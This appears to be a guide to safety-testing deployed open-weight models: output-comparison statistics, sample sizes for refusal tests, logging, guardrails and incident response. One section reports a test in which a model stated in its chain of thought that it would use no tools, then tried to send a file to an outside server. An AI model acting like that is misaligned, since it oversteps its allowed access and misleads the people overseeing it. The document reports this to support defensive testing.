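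In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in data from late 2025 that hosts also differ in how much text they accept and how they report errors. The researchers work for a company that routes requests between hosts, so they have an interest in showing that the choice of host matters. Error handling can distort a safety test, because an automatic judge may record a failed request as a refusal if the request returns an empty message.

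To check a host's copy of an R1 student, a deployer can run the verified original on a rented machine and send both the same prompts with the same settings. The statistical test that Gao and colleagues used doesn't require access to the host's weights. It compares the outputs using

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are responses from the host, $y$ and $y'$ are responses from the original, and $k$ measures how similar two pieces of text are. The value is near zero if responses from different sources are as similar as responses from the same source. With an average of ten responses per prompt, the test detected various kinds of alteration with a median success rate of 77.4 per cent, so a pass is not conclusive. A fail shows that something differs but not whether the difference affects safety.

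### How many prompts an acceptance test needs

Passing a small safety test is weak evidence that a model is safe. If a model passes all 300 independent prompts, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent. This is the $3/n$ rule, which comes from solving $(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$, where $p$ is the failure rate at which a model would pass every prompt only one time in twenty. For the same assurance, the tester needs about 475 prompts if one failure is allowed and about 630 if two are. The tester has to fix the number of prompts beforehand, because adding prompts until the model passes invalidates the calculation.

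The bound also assumes that the judge catches every failure. In one of Kaya's tests, an AI judge found harm in 21.1 per cent of replies, while human labellers found it in 38.3 per cent. Some of the replies the judge flagged were false alarms, and it caught about half of the harmful ones. If such a judge records no failures in 300 prompts, the bound is about 2 per cent.

Comparing two versions takes more prompts. Suppose the original refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests and the tester wants to detect a fall to 90 per cent. At the usual 5 per cent significance level and with 80 per cent power (an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of that size), each version needs

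$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[0.95(0.05)+0.90(0.10)\right]}{(0.95-0.90)^2} \approx 430$$

prompts. A test with 50 prompts per version would usually miss the change.

Sending the same prompts to both versions can reduce the number of prompts needed, because only prompts whose outcome changes provide evidence. The outcome changed for 67 of Kaya's 400 jailbreak prompts. The 4-bit Llama model stopped complying with 54 and started complying with 13. If quantisation had no overall effect, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million tests. When 6 per cent of prompts switch from refusal to compliance and 1 per cent switch the other way, about 220 prompts are enough to detect the five-point fall in refusals.

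Changed verdicts on individual prompts are not evidence that a new version is less safe overall. In Kaya's tests, an 8-bit version changed the verdict on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts without a significant change in the overall rate. Failing to find a significant difference also doesn't prove that two versions are equally safe. The tester should calculate a 90 per cent confidence interval for the change in the overall rate and accept the new version only if the whole interval is below a five-point fall. With 430 shared prompts and 7 per cent of verdicts changing, the interval extends about two points either side of the measured change, so the measured fall has to be below about three points.

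### A test set for one product

For an online shop whose assistant runs on the 8-billion-parameter student, the test set could look like this:

| Prompts | Contents | Condition for acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 450 harmful | Plain requests, jailbreaks and harmful aims spread through long documents, in every language the shop supports | Refusals less than five points below the trusted copy, by the interval above, and above the shop's own minimum |
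| 600 harmless | 250 that sound dangerous, 350 from real customers with personal details removed | Refusals no more than three points above the trusted copy |
| 300 specific to the product | Attempts to obtain refunds, other customers' orders or hidden instructions | No failures |

The 600 harmless prompts are enough to detect a rise in over-refusal from 2 to 5 per cent. The model should answer each prompt several times, because a single refusal may be due to chance. But ten answers to one prompt don't count as ten prompts, because they all respond to the same wording.

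The shop should run the set of harmful prompts twice, first with the guardrail off and then with it on, because the model itself may have stopped refusing, and a good filter can hide this until the filter fails. The product-specific prompts should be run on the complete system, including its tools. The shop should keep some of its prompts private so that no developer can train on them. People should check a sample of the judge's verdicts, including some that it marked safe.

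### What to log and what to screen

When something goes wrong, the deployer needs to reconstruct exactly what ran. The log should record for each request:

- the host, model revision and quantisation
- the versions of the template, system prompt and guardrail
- the temperature, token limit and reason the response stopped
- every tool call, including those the system blocked
- the guardrail's decision and the rule that triggered it

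The conversation text and the chain of thought are useful too, but they may contain personal details. The deployer should delete them after a fixed period and restrict who can read them until then.

A guardrail should always screen the final answer. It should also screen the chain of thought if users can see it, since unsafe reasoning sometimes precedes a safe answer. If the reasoning stays hidden, blocking responses because of it would stop many harmless ones, including refusals in which the model had first considered the danger. Hidden reasoning is better used to trigger alerts for later review. If the model has tools, the guardrail also has to check each action before it happens, because the action may not match the reasoning.

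### An upload attempt in a closed test

A case from October 2026 shows why a model's actions need to be checked separately from its chain of thought. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing during a security test, just after stating in its chain of thought that it would use no tools. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* explains that the task was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection. Cohere said the request could have reached the server from a laptop with ordinary network access.

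Cohere sells its own models to governments and businesses and competes with Qwen, so it gains if customers distrust Chinese open models. Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Outside researchers thought training was the more likely cause. If Alibaba's training tasks routinely saved files to the company's own cloud, the model could have learned to do the same.

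Critics also objected that Cohere had typed the beginning of a network command and let the model complete it, which makes the behaviour more likely. According to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, Cohere maintained that the original attempt happened without this prompting, and published its raw records and a script for reproducing the behaviour. The evidence supports a real but rare fault and doesn't establish intent to steal data.

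Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. A test with 300 actions would have at most a 0.3 per cent chance of detecting it, and a 95 per cent chance would require about 300,000 actions. A service that performs 10 million actions a week could still produce as many as 100 attempts in that time. The practical protection is to block all outgoing connections except those the product needs and to log every blocked attempt. This works whatever the cause of the behaviour and whichever country the model comes from.

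### When to test again

| Event | What to run |
|---|---|
| New weights, fine-tuning or quantisation | The whole test set |
| New host, serving software or template | A comparison with the trusted copy, then the whole test set |
| New system prompt, sampling setting, token limit or tool | The whole test set with the guardrail on, and the harmful prompts with it off |
| A published attack on this model or a close relative | New prompts based on the attack |
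| No known change | 50 fixed harmful prompts each day on a hosted service, and the whole test set every three months |

The daily check is for sudden faults. Its fifty prompts will usually reveal a fall in refusals from 95 to 75 per cent, but not one from 95 to 90. At the 5 per cent significance level, the check will also produce about 18 false alarms a year, so staff should repeat a failed check before acting on it.

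A hosted service may change without notice, so the daily check is more useful there than on the deployer's own machine. Moonshot AI includes a long mathematics test in its newer verifier because short tests can miss memory faults and damage from quantisation. The full set of checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, which is reasonable after a major change but too much to run every day.

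### Responding to a flaw in weights nobody can recall

When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month, as Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out. Each organisation that runs the weights therefore has to handle the flaw itself:

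1. Limit the damage within hours. Switch off the affected tool or feature, tighten the filter, or send requests to another model that has already passed the tests.
2. Save the logs and an exact copy of the weights, settings and templates before changing them.
3. Try to reproduce the fault on the verified original. If it appears there, it is probably in the weights. If it appears only on the service, look for a fault in the quantisation, template or serving software.
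4. Use the records of ancestry to find other models that may share it, including quantised copies and models fine-tuned from the same weights.
5. Replace or repair the model and run the whole test set. Add the prompts that exposed the flaw, with variations, so that the repair can't pass by recognising a few exact phrases.
6. Tell affected users, the host and the developer, and report to the authorities where the law requires it.

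The deployer should prepare the controls in step 1 before launch and practise using them. Keeping the previous approved version lets the deployer switch back quickly, but this doesn't help if that version has the same flaw.

The developer should publish a corrected model under a new version number, mark the old version as unsafe, and notify repositories and the hosts it knows of. It should also publish a test that others can use to check whether their copy is affected. If the test would reveal how to exploit the flaw, the developer can give it to hosts and large deployers first. However, the developer can't privately warn everyone who downloaded the weights, because it has no list of them.
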